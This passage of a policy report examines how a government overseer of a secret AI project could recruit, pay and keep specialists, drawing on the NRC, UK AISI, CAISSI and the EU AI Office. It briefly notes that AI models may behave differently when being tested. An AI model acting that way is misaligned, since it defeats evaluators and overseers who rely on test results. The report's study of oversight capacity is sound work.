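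### The departures of 2025 and 2026

Between 1 January 2025 and 19 April 2026, 510 permanent employees left the NRC and 59 joined. Of those who left, 67% retired and most of the others resigned. The 510 include 112 people who took the government's deferred resignation offer, which also emptied many posts at Hanford. The agency dismissed only four people, according to Freedom Bunker, but attrition rose from 7.6% in fiscal 2024 to 12.4% in fiscal 2025.

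A regulator can therefore lose a lot of expertise with almost no layoffs. The Inspector General had found that a third of NRC employees were already eligible to retire, double the government-wide average. Anything that encouraged staff to leave was likely to remove the most experienced people first. The head of personnel told the commissioners that losing so many senior leaders had created a "knowledge vacuum". FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reported that Commissioner Bradley Crowell expected interns and fellows to take their places and called the situation "unsustainable".

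Meanwhile the White House was asking the agency to do more. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reorganise, reduce its staff and license reactors faster. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reports that the order calls for decisions on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12 months. The order also led to more than two dozen revisions of the agency's regulations, many of them due within the same few months. In fiscal 2025 the personnel office alone had to carry out 15 new federal directives and write 130 reports.

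The NRC was short of staff even though it had the money to employ more. The budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut 196 FTEs, which implies that the 2026 budget paid for about 2,800. In the spring the NRC expected to use only 2,282 of them, more than 500 below the 2026 level and more than 300 below the reduced level planned for 2027. In the first half of fiscal 2026 it hired 17 people while 289 left, counting temporary staff. Recruitment has since improved, and by late April another 56 permanent recruits and returning employees were waiting to start.

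### Fewer staff and faster reviews

So far the NRC's licensing work has not slowed. It approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small modular reactor, in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. Officials told GAO that more efficient methods could make about 300 posts unnecessary, which is more than half of the net loss of staff. Most of the people GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or delays. Freedom Bunker takes this as evidence that the agency had more staff than it needed.

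The argument has some force, because the NRC spent nearly four years reviewing Vogtle when the agency was near its largest size. But a review's speed is easier to observe than its quality. If tired or inexperienced reviewers miss a design flaw, nobody may notice until the reactor has been running for years. Officials also have an interest in saying they can cope. GAO thought it was too soon to judge whether the new methods had made up for the lost staff.

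Crowell told senators that the agency was meeting its deadlines because it was handling applications more or less one at a time, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. He expected trouble when several arrived together for different technologies. An overseer of a single project would have fewer competing reviews. But it could still have to investigate a serious incident in one model the same week the project sought permission to train the next, and it would need the same few specialists for both.

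The NRC plans to speed up reviews by using test data from the Energy Department and the Defense Department, a shortcut that would be dangerous for an AI overseer. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told senators that the agency would check whether the data met its requirements but would not repeat the Energy Department's fuel tests. He did not directly answer questions about how it would establish that the data were valid. Relying on another agency's tests may be reasonable for nuclear fuel, which behaves the same whether or not it is being observed, but an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. An overseer short of staff would be tempted to accept the project's own results anyway.

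### What fee funding does for a regulator

In principle, fees should make a regulator's income steadier. The NRC charges for specific work, such as reviews and inspections, and collects annual fees from licence holders. Charges for specific work came to $213.4 million in fiscal 2025, about a quarter of the fee income the NRC planned for the following year, so most of its income doesn't depend on how many applications arrive.

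Fee funding gave the staff little protection in 2025. The hiring freeze and the resignation offer applied to the NRC regardless of how it was funded. When the government shut down in October, much of the agency's work stopped, its billing fell, and it failed to complete some of that year's planned inspections. Fees cover the cost of an NRC employee, but the agency still needs permission from Congress to spend the money and from the White House to hire.

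The NRC's dependence on industry is easier to see. The executive order enforces its licensing deadlines by limiting the fees the NRC can recover, and in July 2026 GAO (2026) reviewed a rule that sets fixed caps on service fees. A reviewer who takes another three months to examine a difficult design may now cost the agency money. Similarly, the officials were reluctant to give targeted raises because applicants would have had to pay for them.

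For a government AI project, a fee for each review would be worse still. The project would be the overseer's only customer, and its managers would have a financial reason to object to every additional test. Congress could instead give the overseer a fixed percentage of the project's budget, so that its funding grew with the project and did not depend on the number of reviews. The law would also have to exempt the overseer from hiring freezes and let it keep working through a shutdown.

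### How long rebuilding takes

At a rough estimate from its own figures, the NRC would need between two and four and a half years to replace the 480 people it lost between July 2024 and June 2026. This assumes that it again hires 300 to 400 people a year, as GAO advised in 2007, and that attrition returns to 7.6%, or about 190 people a year, so that the staff grows by 110 to 210 a year. If the promised savings of 300 posts are real, the agency could regain the capacity it needs in one to two years.

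Gaining experience takes longer. An apprentice who started in July 2026 will finish the introductory programme in early 2028 and will still be junior. The Hanford employees who counted as new hires after as many as five years worked for a different agency but did comparable work. The NRC also has to compete for experts. By October, investors had put $4.6 billion into American nuclear start-ups in 2026, and half of the outside organisations and experts GAO interviewed had hired former NRC staff.

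An AI overseer would be less vulnerable to retirements, because most of its specialists would be young. But they would leave for other jobs, and a small agency can lose an entire skill when a few people go. If an overseer with 80 specialists lost staff at the NRC's rate of 16% in two years, 13 people would leave, possibly including everyone who could inspect a model's internals. Sensible precautions include having at least two people working on every critical skill and taking on trainees every year, even when there is little work for them. The NRC began taking on trainees every year in 2026, after many of its long-serving staff had left.

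## How have government AI institutes recruited experts?

Unlike the nuclear agencies, three newer public bodies recruit machine-learning specialists: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the European Union's AI Office. All three examine private companies' models, so none has had to find staff who can work inside a secret project. On the available figures, UK AISI has the largest technical team, but it has no legal power over the companies. The AI Office has the strongest powers and was enforcing the EU's AI law with 71 people in summer 2026. CAISSI had stopped hiring by that autumn.

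### UK AISI: size and money

UK AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In August 2025 it said it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. A New York Times article of May 2026, which also ran as The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, put the total at roughly 100. The institute is unlikely to have lost 150 people in nine months while its funding was secure. The newspaper may have counted only technical staff, since its figure is close to the technical headcount.

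The government awarded UK AISI £240 million in 2025, and the institute's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. If it has 250 staff, the annual budget comes to £264,000 per head, or about $350,000. The DNFSB spends slightly more per head, but UK AISI also has to pay for running large models out of its budget.

In October 2026 the UK government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, though it is unclear how many years this covers. The same budget set aside £100 million for an AI biosecurity laboratory, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*, and £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The laboratory and the unit will probably compete with UK AISI for some of the same people.

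### Class approvals

British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, can make exceptions under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act if the needs of the service justify them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how UK AISI came to rely on this power.

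UK AISI approached the Commission in 2024 because its competitors hired so quickly. Specialists in frontier AI normally start work a week after applying, and the people the institute wanted had come to expect this. The department also argued that the team had to start work urgently and that the rest of government lacked the skills. The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals". The Commission sets conditions for a type of post, and the institute can then fill a small number of those posts without a full competition.

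The conditions cover the role and the method of selection, which must include technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reports regularly to the Commission, which monitors its use of the approvals and publishes the exceptions approved for senior posts. After the institute showed it could follow the rules, the Commission let the department make more exceptions. The Commission has since offered class approvals to other organisations.

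UK AISI probably doesn't match the companies' one-week pace. Its August 2026 advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, lists an application, a screening interview, a take-home test and three more interviews, followed by security clearance. The Commission gives no figures for how long the institute takes to hire or how many people it has hired through class approvals. The approvals have clearly removed a legal obstacle, but it is unknown how much time they save.

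For an overseer, the safeguards may be as useful as the speed. A body that picks its own experts without competition can be accused of hiring supporters or opponents of the project. Approval and monitoring by an outside regulator would help answer that accusation.

### How UK AISI pays people

UK AISI pays technical staff a base salary plus a "technical allowance", which is ordinary income that they can spend as they like. The August 2026 advert gives these bands:

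| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up roughly 40% to 50% of total pay. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so their pay differs only in the allowance. The institute can therefore raise an expert's pay substantially without changing the base scale. A separate allowance is one way to avoid the difficulty NRC officials saw in giving raises to selected people.

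The allowance is worth less to employees than the same amount in base salary, because the employer pays its 28.97% pension contribution only on the base. At Level 7 that contribution is about £21,600 a year, but it would be about £42,000 if it were paid on the full £145,000.

These bands are also open to people who aren't leading scientists. The advertised post is for someone who can manage research programmes and talk to researchers on equal terms, and applicants needn't be machine-learning researchers.

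### Whom UK AISI can hire

The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and will sponsor their visas, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules, which admit Commonwealth citizens and people with settled status, among others. Some research posts don't require a security clearance.

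For posts that do need clearance, the main obstacle is how long a candidate has lived in Britain. The careers page lists a usual minimum of two years for SC and ten for DV, but the August 2026 advert, for a post that requires SC, lists five years as the normal requirement. The institute will sponsor clearance for successful candidates who don't already have it.

This has helped it recruit abroad. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco and leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards. The institute also attracted Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Leung is now its chief technology adviser and has advised the prime minister on AI.

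Nobody seems to have published a turnover rate. By November 2026 the careers page listed Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an academic, as a former research director. Two senior departures in about three years would not be unusual for a body that recruits from companies and universities, but they are weak evidence of how often the other 90 or so technical staff leave.

### CAISSI's budget and hiring

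CAISSI was first called the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and tests companies' models under voluntary agreements.

Reports of CAISI's budget vary, but it received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. An Associated Press story from November 2026, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, also gives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. The larger sums cited in discussions of CAISI, $20 million and $100 million, are proposals in Congress, and it has not received them.

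NIST's careers page gives no headcount. At the DNFSB's cost of $375,000 per person, $10 million would pay for about 27 people, including support staff, and leave almost nothing for computing. The actual number could be higher if other agencies lend the centre staff, or lower if the centre spends heavily on running models.

The centre hires only US citizens and expects them to work in person, in Washington or in downtown San Francisco. The San Francisco office lets it recruit experts there without asking them to move across the country, but they still have to go through the federal application system. When the centre wanted an AI research scientist in December 2025, it advertised for an "IT Specialist" at $120,579 to $195,200 a year, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. It accepted applications for 25 days, and only through the government's jobs website. Officials would read only the first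 two pages of a résumé and would give no credit for past work unless the applicant listed its dates and weekly hours. People who had already filled in the centre's own expression-of-interest form still had to apply.

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams, which cover the security of AI agents, testing in real-world use, chemistry and biology, cyber attack, frontier models and partnerships. At the end of September 2026, none of them was hiring. The team that tests AI in real-world use still took part in a research fellowship run through the National Academies, with two application rounds a year.

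Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that it was hard to recruit testing experts who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to attract talented people for "tours of duty" and agreed that it could use more resources.

### CAISSI's unsettled year

The centre had three heads between April and July 2026. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* reported that a Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, was still filling in as head.

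Meanwhile the administration was moving part of the testing into secret agencies. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Senator Ted Budd (2026) described in a letter to the White House later that month. The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process to measure how well advanced models can carry out cyber attacks. The director of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd was also responding to press reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. He asked the White House to let it keep publishing and work alongside the NSA. The centre was still not publishing anything in November.

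The order is an awkward precedent for an overseer. Once cyber testing became classified, the government gave the lead to agencies with experience of secret work rather than to the centre where it had gathered its AI specialists. The centre still evaluates models before release, but an overseer would need to employ both AI specialists and people with experience of secret work.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently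 been asked to report informally to a White House office. The careers page still lists the centre as reporting to the director of NIST.

Some observers think a closer link with the White House could bring the centre attention and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. The link could also help or hurt recruitment, because some experts want to work near decision-makers and others want to publish their findings. The Associated Press reported that the centre had lost staff, but gave no numbers or reasons.

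### A bill to put CAISSI into law

A bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because he felt nobody could yet know the right figure. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also asked for the centre to get more money.

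At the same rough cost per person as before, $20 million would support about 53 people and $100 million about 267, which is close to UK AISI's total. FedScoop reports no special pay authority in the bill. Without that authority, extra money could pay for more posts but might not raise the top salary. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

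A law would give the centre some protection, since an administration can close or redirect an office that exists only by executive decision. But the DNFSB has had its own statute since 1988 and still has empty board seats.

### The EU AI Office's duties and staff

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request access to the models. Developers that break the rules risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security at leading developers, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

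Reports of the office's size differ mainly because they count different groups. The office has about 145 staff in all, according to *EU blir världens AI-polis* in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, but many work on research funding, innovation and other matters. The two units that do most of the enforcement had 71 people in the summer, according to *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* in Politis. One unit handles regulation and compliance. The other, the AI safety unit, examines how dangers such as cyber attacks and loss of control are managed in the most advanced models.

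The EU's safety unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had earlier told the European Parliament that it had more than 40, most with technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). By either count, the EU has around 40 people to check the safety of every frontier model on its market. They can call on a panel of 60 independent scientists and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

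Outsiders think this is far too few. The researcher Théophile Touzet, whom Dagens PS cites, estimates that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that the two enforcement units need at least 200 people between them.

The shortage affects what the office can check. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament told EU leaders in a November 2026 letter that the law's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked for enough capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. A government project's overseer would have the same problem if it could read the project's safety case but not repeat the tests.

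### How the EU hires

In July 2026, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was expanding by 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. However, the official call for applications, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), describes about 40 contract posts that should become available during 2027 if the budget allows, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel them. If the Commission fills all 40 and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. Some of the recruits will be lawyers, paralegals and administrators, and the call does not give the number of posts for technical specialists.

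Applicants need EU citizenship, a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a working knowledge of a second. They must register in a recruitment database and then send the office a separate form. When a post comes up, the office searches the forms for the best matches and may invite them to a multiple-choice test or an interview. Passing the test doesn't guarantee an offer. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six.

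Specialists on these contracts have to leave or find another kind of post when they reach the six-year limit, even if they want to stay. UK AISI's exceptions from open competition are also for fixed periods. An overseer using such contracts would have to keep recruiting even if nobody resigned.

Salaries in 2025 adverts ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. According to Transformer, that is good pay by academic standards but tiny compared with what leading AI companies offer, and rigid pay scales leave managers little room to offer more. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation and funds Transformer's publisher. The NRC's Inspector General had a similar fear about that agency's 148-day hiring process.

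Informal pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities has slowed hiring further. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that few AI experts are European nationals, and that many move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

A post can stay vacant even when many people apply. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, reported that the European Commission had not filled the post by May 2025 despite dozens of applications. Applications had closed in December 2024, and the post stayed vacant for at least nine months after that. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. It may have found most of the applicants unsuitable or just been slow to choose.

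The office has still attracted some strong people, including a researcher from Oxford and RAND, one from Google and one from UK AISI. But at least two of its staff moved to UK AISI in 2025. There seems to be no public turnover rate for the office or the other two bodies.

### Why the results differ

| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250 in August 2025, about 90 technical | Perhaps 27, judging by its budget | About 145, of whom 71 in enforcement |
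| Budget | About £66 million a year | $10 million a year | €46.5 million at its start |
| Top advertised pay | £145,000 (about $193,000) | $195,200 | About $120,000, lightly taxed |
| Hiring route | Exceptions from open competition | Federal jobs website | Database, test and one-year contract |
| Nationality | Almost any for technical posts | US citizens | EU citizens |
| Known departures | Two senior scientists | Two directors and an unknown number of staff | At least two, to UK AISI |

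UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have advertised almost the same top salary, so a higher pay ceiling cannot explain why UK AISI is larger. A more likely cause is its budget, which is about eight times larger. With $10 million a year, CAISI would have stayed small even if it had hired people within a week and let them publish everything. The salaries aren't fully comparable, though, because a researcher in San Francisco probably gives up much more money to take $195,200 than one in London does to take £145,000.

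Nationality rules also directly limit whom an institute can hire. If Davies's team in London followed CAISSI's rules, it could not hire a British or French researcher, and under the AI Office's rules it could not hire an American. UK AISI doesn't publish its staff's nationalities, so it is harder to say how many people it gains by not having those rules.

UK AISI pays more than the EU AI Office, hires from more countries and without open competition, and is in a city with many AI researchers. It also began with £100 million, roughly twice the AI Office's starting budget. Any of these differences could explain why staff moved from Brussels to London. The AI Office's strong legal powers haven't been enough to solve its hiring problems, but they may have attracted people who would otherwise have stayed away.

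The effect of mission on recruitment is the hardest to isolate. All three bodies offer work on an important problem, and UK AISI also offers early access to new models, freedom from commercial pressure and opportunities to publish. The halt to CAISSI's publications might have shown how much experts care about publishing, but the centre had no vacancies in late September, so there were no applications to compare.

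A secret project's overseer could copy UK AISI's technical allowance and class approvals, but it could not offer the same freedom to publish or send an uncleared foreign researcher to read training logs. Staff at a British overseer would need DV for regular access to Top Secret material, and someone who moved to Britain in 2026 would usually have to wait until 2036 to get it. The overseer might get round some of these limits by having uncleared specialists develop tests on commercial models and a smaller cleared team run them on the project's own models, but the specialists might then never learn whether their tests had worked.

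## Can the overseer compete on pay?

The overseer could not match an AI company's total pay, because most of that pay comes in shares. If it had its own pay scale, it could come fairly close on cash, and the cost would be very small compared with the project's budget. It would also have to compete with the project, which might hire through contractors and so avoid civil-service pay limits.

### What AI companies pay

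The best recent figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had to disclose its staff costs before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The company spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 employees between July and September, according to Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That is nearly $1.3 million per employee at an annual rate. About $1.1 billion of the total was stock, according to the French article *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*, which leaves roughly $460,000 a year per employee in other staff costs. These averages include administrators, so experienced researchers probably get more.

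The averages also leave out a large part of the stock. Restricted stock units are promises of shares that employees receive over time, and Anthropic did not count them as an expense before it listed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* puts the expense still to be recorded for them at $23.7 billion, or about $4.5 million per employee, spread over an average of about two years.

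At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic's staff held a combined stake worth around $232 billion, an average of $44 million each, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. A few large holdings pull that average up. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million and as many as 2,800 hold more than $10 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million in vested equity, meaning equity they would keep if they left. Both estimates come from models, because the company has not published individual holdings.

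An overseer has little hope of hiring Anthropic employees who would lose large unvested gains by leaving. At the end of September, the company's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which $46 billion had not vested, or about $8.7 million per employee. A government supplement of $200,000 a year would total $800,000 over four years, less than a tenth of that. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they would give up by going, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*.

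People whose shares have vested are better prospects. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and can sell up to another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Some had already sold in April, in a $4.66 billion share purchase open to selected shareholders, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. By mid-2027, the difference between $200,000 and $400,000 may hardly matter to a sizeable group of experienced people. The overseer should approach them then, although they would probably have to sell their remaining shares to take the job.

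No public body could match the most extreme offers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his best people signing bonuses of up to $100 million. But the gap also extends to administrative jobs. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative business partner job at $140,000 to $190,000 plus equity. The top of that range was $5,200 below the highest salary CAISI advertised for an AI research scientist a year and a half later.

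### The project as a rival employer

American nuclear weapons work shows how a government can run a secret programme mostly with people who are not on its payroll. NNSA has about 1,800 federal staff, who oversee more than 55,000 contractor employees, or about 30 for each federal employee, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024). Contractors run the weapons laboratories, and their employees are not civil servants, so civil-service pay scales do not apply to them.

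NNSA struggles to recruit and keep federal staff. GAO attributes this partly to intense competition with other agencies and the private sector for people with scarce skills. NNSA's planned budget requests through fiscal 2026 left it about 200 posts short of the number it had judged necessary in a 2020 study. It is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from contractors' pay, or what premium contractors would have to offer a machine-learning specialist.

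For an AI project, the pay gap would depend on who employed the researchers. If the government took control through the Defense Production Act but left the companies as employers, researchers might keep their company salaries and shares, and the overseer would have to compete with the pay figures above at the organisation it was checking. If the government hired them directly on civil-service terms, the gap would disappear, but the project would have the same trouble recruiting as the overseer, on a much larger scale. Its managers would surely ask for an exemption from those terms, and Congress could insist that any exemption cover the overseer too.

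The overseer's specialists would also find it unusually easy to move to a contractor inside the project. They would already know the models and the people, might work on the same site, and would have shown that they can get a clearance, so even a modest raise might tempt them.

### The federal pay ceiling and the ways above it

In 2025, the highest General Schedule salary was $195,200 a year. Total pay for most employees, including bonuses, cannot exceed level I of the Executive Schedule, the highest rate on the pay scale for top officials. Level I was $250,600 in 2025, so bonuses could add at most $55,400 to the highest General Schedule salary. In 2026, level I is $253,100.

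The table draws on *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 think-tank brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, and on *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) by Scott Kupor. Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal personnel rules.

| Route | Maximum | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Special salary rates for jobs that are hard to fill | The General Schedule limit | OPM |
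| Awards | $10,000 a year, or $25,000 with further approval | The agency, then OPM |
| Recruitment and retention bonuses | 25% of salary, or 50% with further approval; total pay no higher than level I | The agency, then OPM |
| Critical position pay | $253,100 | OPM, after consulting the White House budget office |
| Critical position pay above level I | No fixed limit; $400,000 for one group of posts | The director of OPM, in writing, after the same consultation |
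| Highly Qualified Experts, at the Pentagon only | Extra payments outside the normal range | The head of the Pentagon |
| A pay scale for one agency | Whatever the law allows | Congress |

Critical position pay is the only route in the table that could let an overseer pay a specialist well over $250,000 without a new law. It covers posts that need extremely high expertise and are critical to an important mission. Until August 2026, any rate above level I needed the president's personal approval. OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) moved that decision to OPM's director and removed some other hurdles. Agencies had barely used the power before then, and in 2025 they reported paying only 25 people this way, though they had permission for 65 posts.

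There is now a precedent for much higher pay. In May 2026 President Trump approved rates of up to $400,000 for as many as 400 people working on national security investments. *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (Kupor, 2026) describes them as investment, engineering, financial and legal professionals who will help expand supplies of critical minerals and other strategic goods. The government could hardly argue that AI safety experts are worth less than these professionals.

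However, critical pay would be a poor basis for an entire technical staff. The law limits it to 800 posts across the government. If the investment programme uses its 400 and the earlier 65 remain, other agencies have 335 to share, and an overseer with 80 specialists would need almost a quarter of them. An agency must also explain in each request why other incentives have failed or would fail. For pay above level I, it must supply market pay data and proof that the candidate is exceptionally well qualified, which would rule out a trainee two years out of university.

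Critical pay could also threaten the overseer's independence. After consulting the White House budget office, OPM can withdraw a post's critical pay authority if it considers the authority no longer necessary. Employees cannot appeal if they knew in advance that the higher rate was temporary. Both offices answer to the president, who would also be in charge of the project. The White House could find a reason to cut the pay of staff who wrote a damning report, without dismissing them. The overseer's pay scale would be safer if it were written into the overseer's own statute.

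The NRC's recent powers would not solve the problem, because they cap pay at level III of the Executive Schedule. Salvador and colleagues instead propose copying the Pentagon's expert programme across government, so that each agency could hire up to 20 AI specialists on flexible terms. Twenty specialists would be a quarter of an 80-person technical staff, which might be enough to cover the scarcest skills.

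The government has also found a way to ease the loss of company shares. Under Tech Force, a programme that brings technologists into federal agencies, people can take leave from a private employer, work full time for the government and keep their deferred pay. Tech Force had hired about 200 people by June 2026. This may suit someone who modernises a benefits website, but an overseer's inspector could have a conflict of interest, because the project they judge might depend on the company in which they hold shares.

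### Whether higher pay keeps staff

The best-known test of higher public pay took place at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Around 2001 the agency was losing accountants, lawyers and examiners at almost twice the government-wide rate, GAO told Congress in 2003. It had already tried special pay rates and retention bonuses, GAO noted in 2002, but staff shortages were still delaying its reviews of rules and its guidance to industry.

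In April 2002 the SEC told Congress that pay was the main reason its staff left. They earned much less than they could in similar private-sector jobs, and less than staff at other financial regulators. The Pay Parity Act had just allowed the SEC to close the gap with the other regulators, but the SEC said it neither expected nor wanted to match private-sector pay.

SEC staff felt better about their pay afterwards, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004), which compared their views in spring 2004 with a 2001 survey that had found them overwhelmingly dissatisfied with it. They had also become happier with their jobs and work-life balance, according to Government Executive's *Job satisfaction increasing at financial regulatory agency* (2004). They were less content with how the agency was run, as the headline of FEDweek's *SEC Employees OK With Pay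 But Not Management, Says Survey* indicates.

A survey of attitudes cannot show how many people stayed because of the money. Some of the unhappiest employees had presumably left before the second survey. Too much else changed in those three years to attribute the improvement to pay alone. The SEC introduced work-life programmes, signed a union contract in August 2002 and received a large budget increase in 2003, which may have eased the workload. The technology boom had also ended, so private employers were probably making fewer offers.

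A comparison between regulators gives some further support. The National Treasury Employees Union, which represented staff at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), told the Senate Banking Committee that annual turnover there was below 5%. The FDIC, a bank regulator, already paid more than the SEC. The comparison is fairly good because the two agencies' employees sometimes worked together on similar tasks. But the union was campaigning for a pay rise, so it had a reason to choose an example that helped its case.

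There is little recent evidence because agencies rarely check what their bonuses achieve. NNSA has offered payments to recruit and retain people, but GAO found in 2024 that NNSA did not regularly assess the results. NNSA had only begun to do so by February 2026. The NRC's records had the same gap. An overseer could avoid this gap at little expense by recording every refused offer and every resignation, with the reason and the competing salary.

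Judging by the SEC case, closing an obvious pay gap between neighbouring public employers probably helps, but the case offers little evidence about what happens when a rival pays five times as much. The overseer's closest equivalent to the SEC's better-paying neighbours is the project itself, so the most useful benchmark for the overseer's pay scale is the project's cash pay for the same skills. The DNFSB's troubles in 2018 also show that people leave badly run agencies for reasons that have little to do with money.

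### What an extra $200,000 each would cost

Suppose the overseer has 80 technical staff, like the DNFSB, and pays each of them an extra $200,000 a year. The cost is

80 × $200,000 = $16 million

or about 36% of a DNFSB-sized budget of $45 million. Someone at the top of the General Schedule would then earn about $395,000, just inside the $400,000 precedent. That is around 85% of what Anthropic spends per head apart from stock, though the company's figure probably includes benefits as well as salary. It is about 30% of the company's average once stock is included. Matching that full average for 80 people would cost about $103 million a year, more than twice the DNFSB's entire budget.

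The overseer could instead use the same $16 million to employ about 43 more people, at the DNFSB's average cost of $375,000 each. If good candidates are turning down the jobs it already has, extra posts will not help, and higher pay is the better use of the money. As a compromise, the overseer could pay the supplement only for the skills that are hardest to find, which would cost $4 million for 20 people. Colleagues who do equally important work in less fashionable fields might resent this.

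All these sums are tiny next to the cost of frontier AI. Anthropic has long-term purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, and expects to spend about half of that through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That averages more than $100 billion a year, so the $16 million supplement would cover a little over an hour of this spending. A secret project without millions of customers might need much less computing, but even if it spent only a hundredth as much, the supplement would equal about 1.5% of its annual computing bill.

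So a government that can afford the project can afford to pay the overseer's staff well. The obstacle is more likely to be political. A specialist on $395,000 would earn over $140,000 more than the official rate for a cabinet secretary, and Congress would have to defend that salary to voters and to every other agency that cannot fill its posts.

### What the overseer can offer besides money

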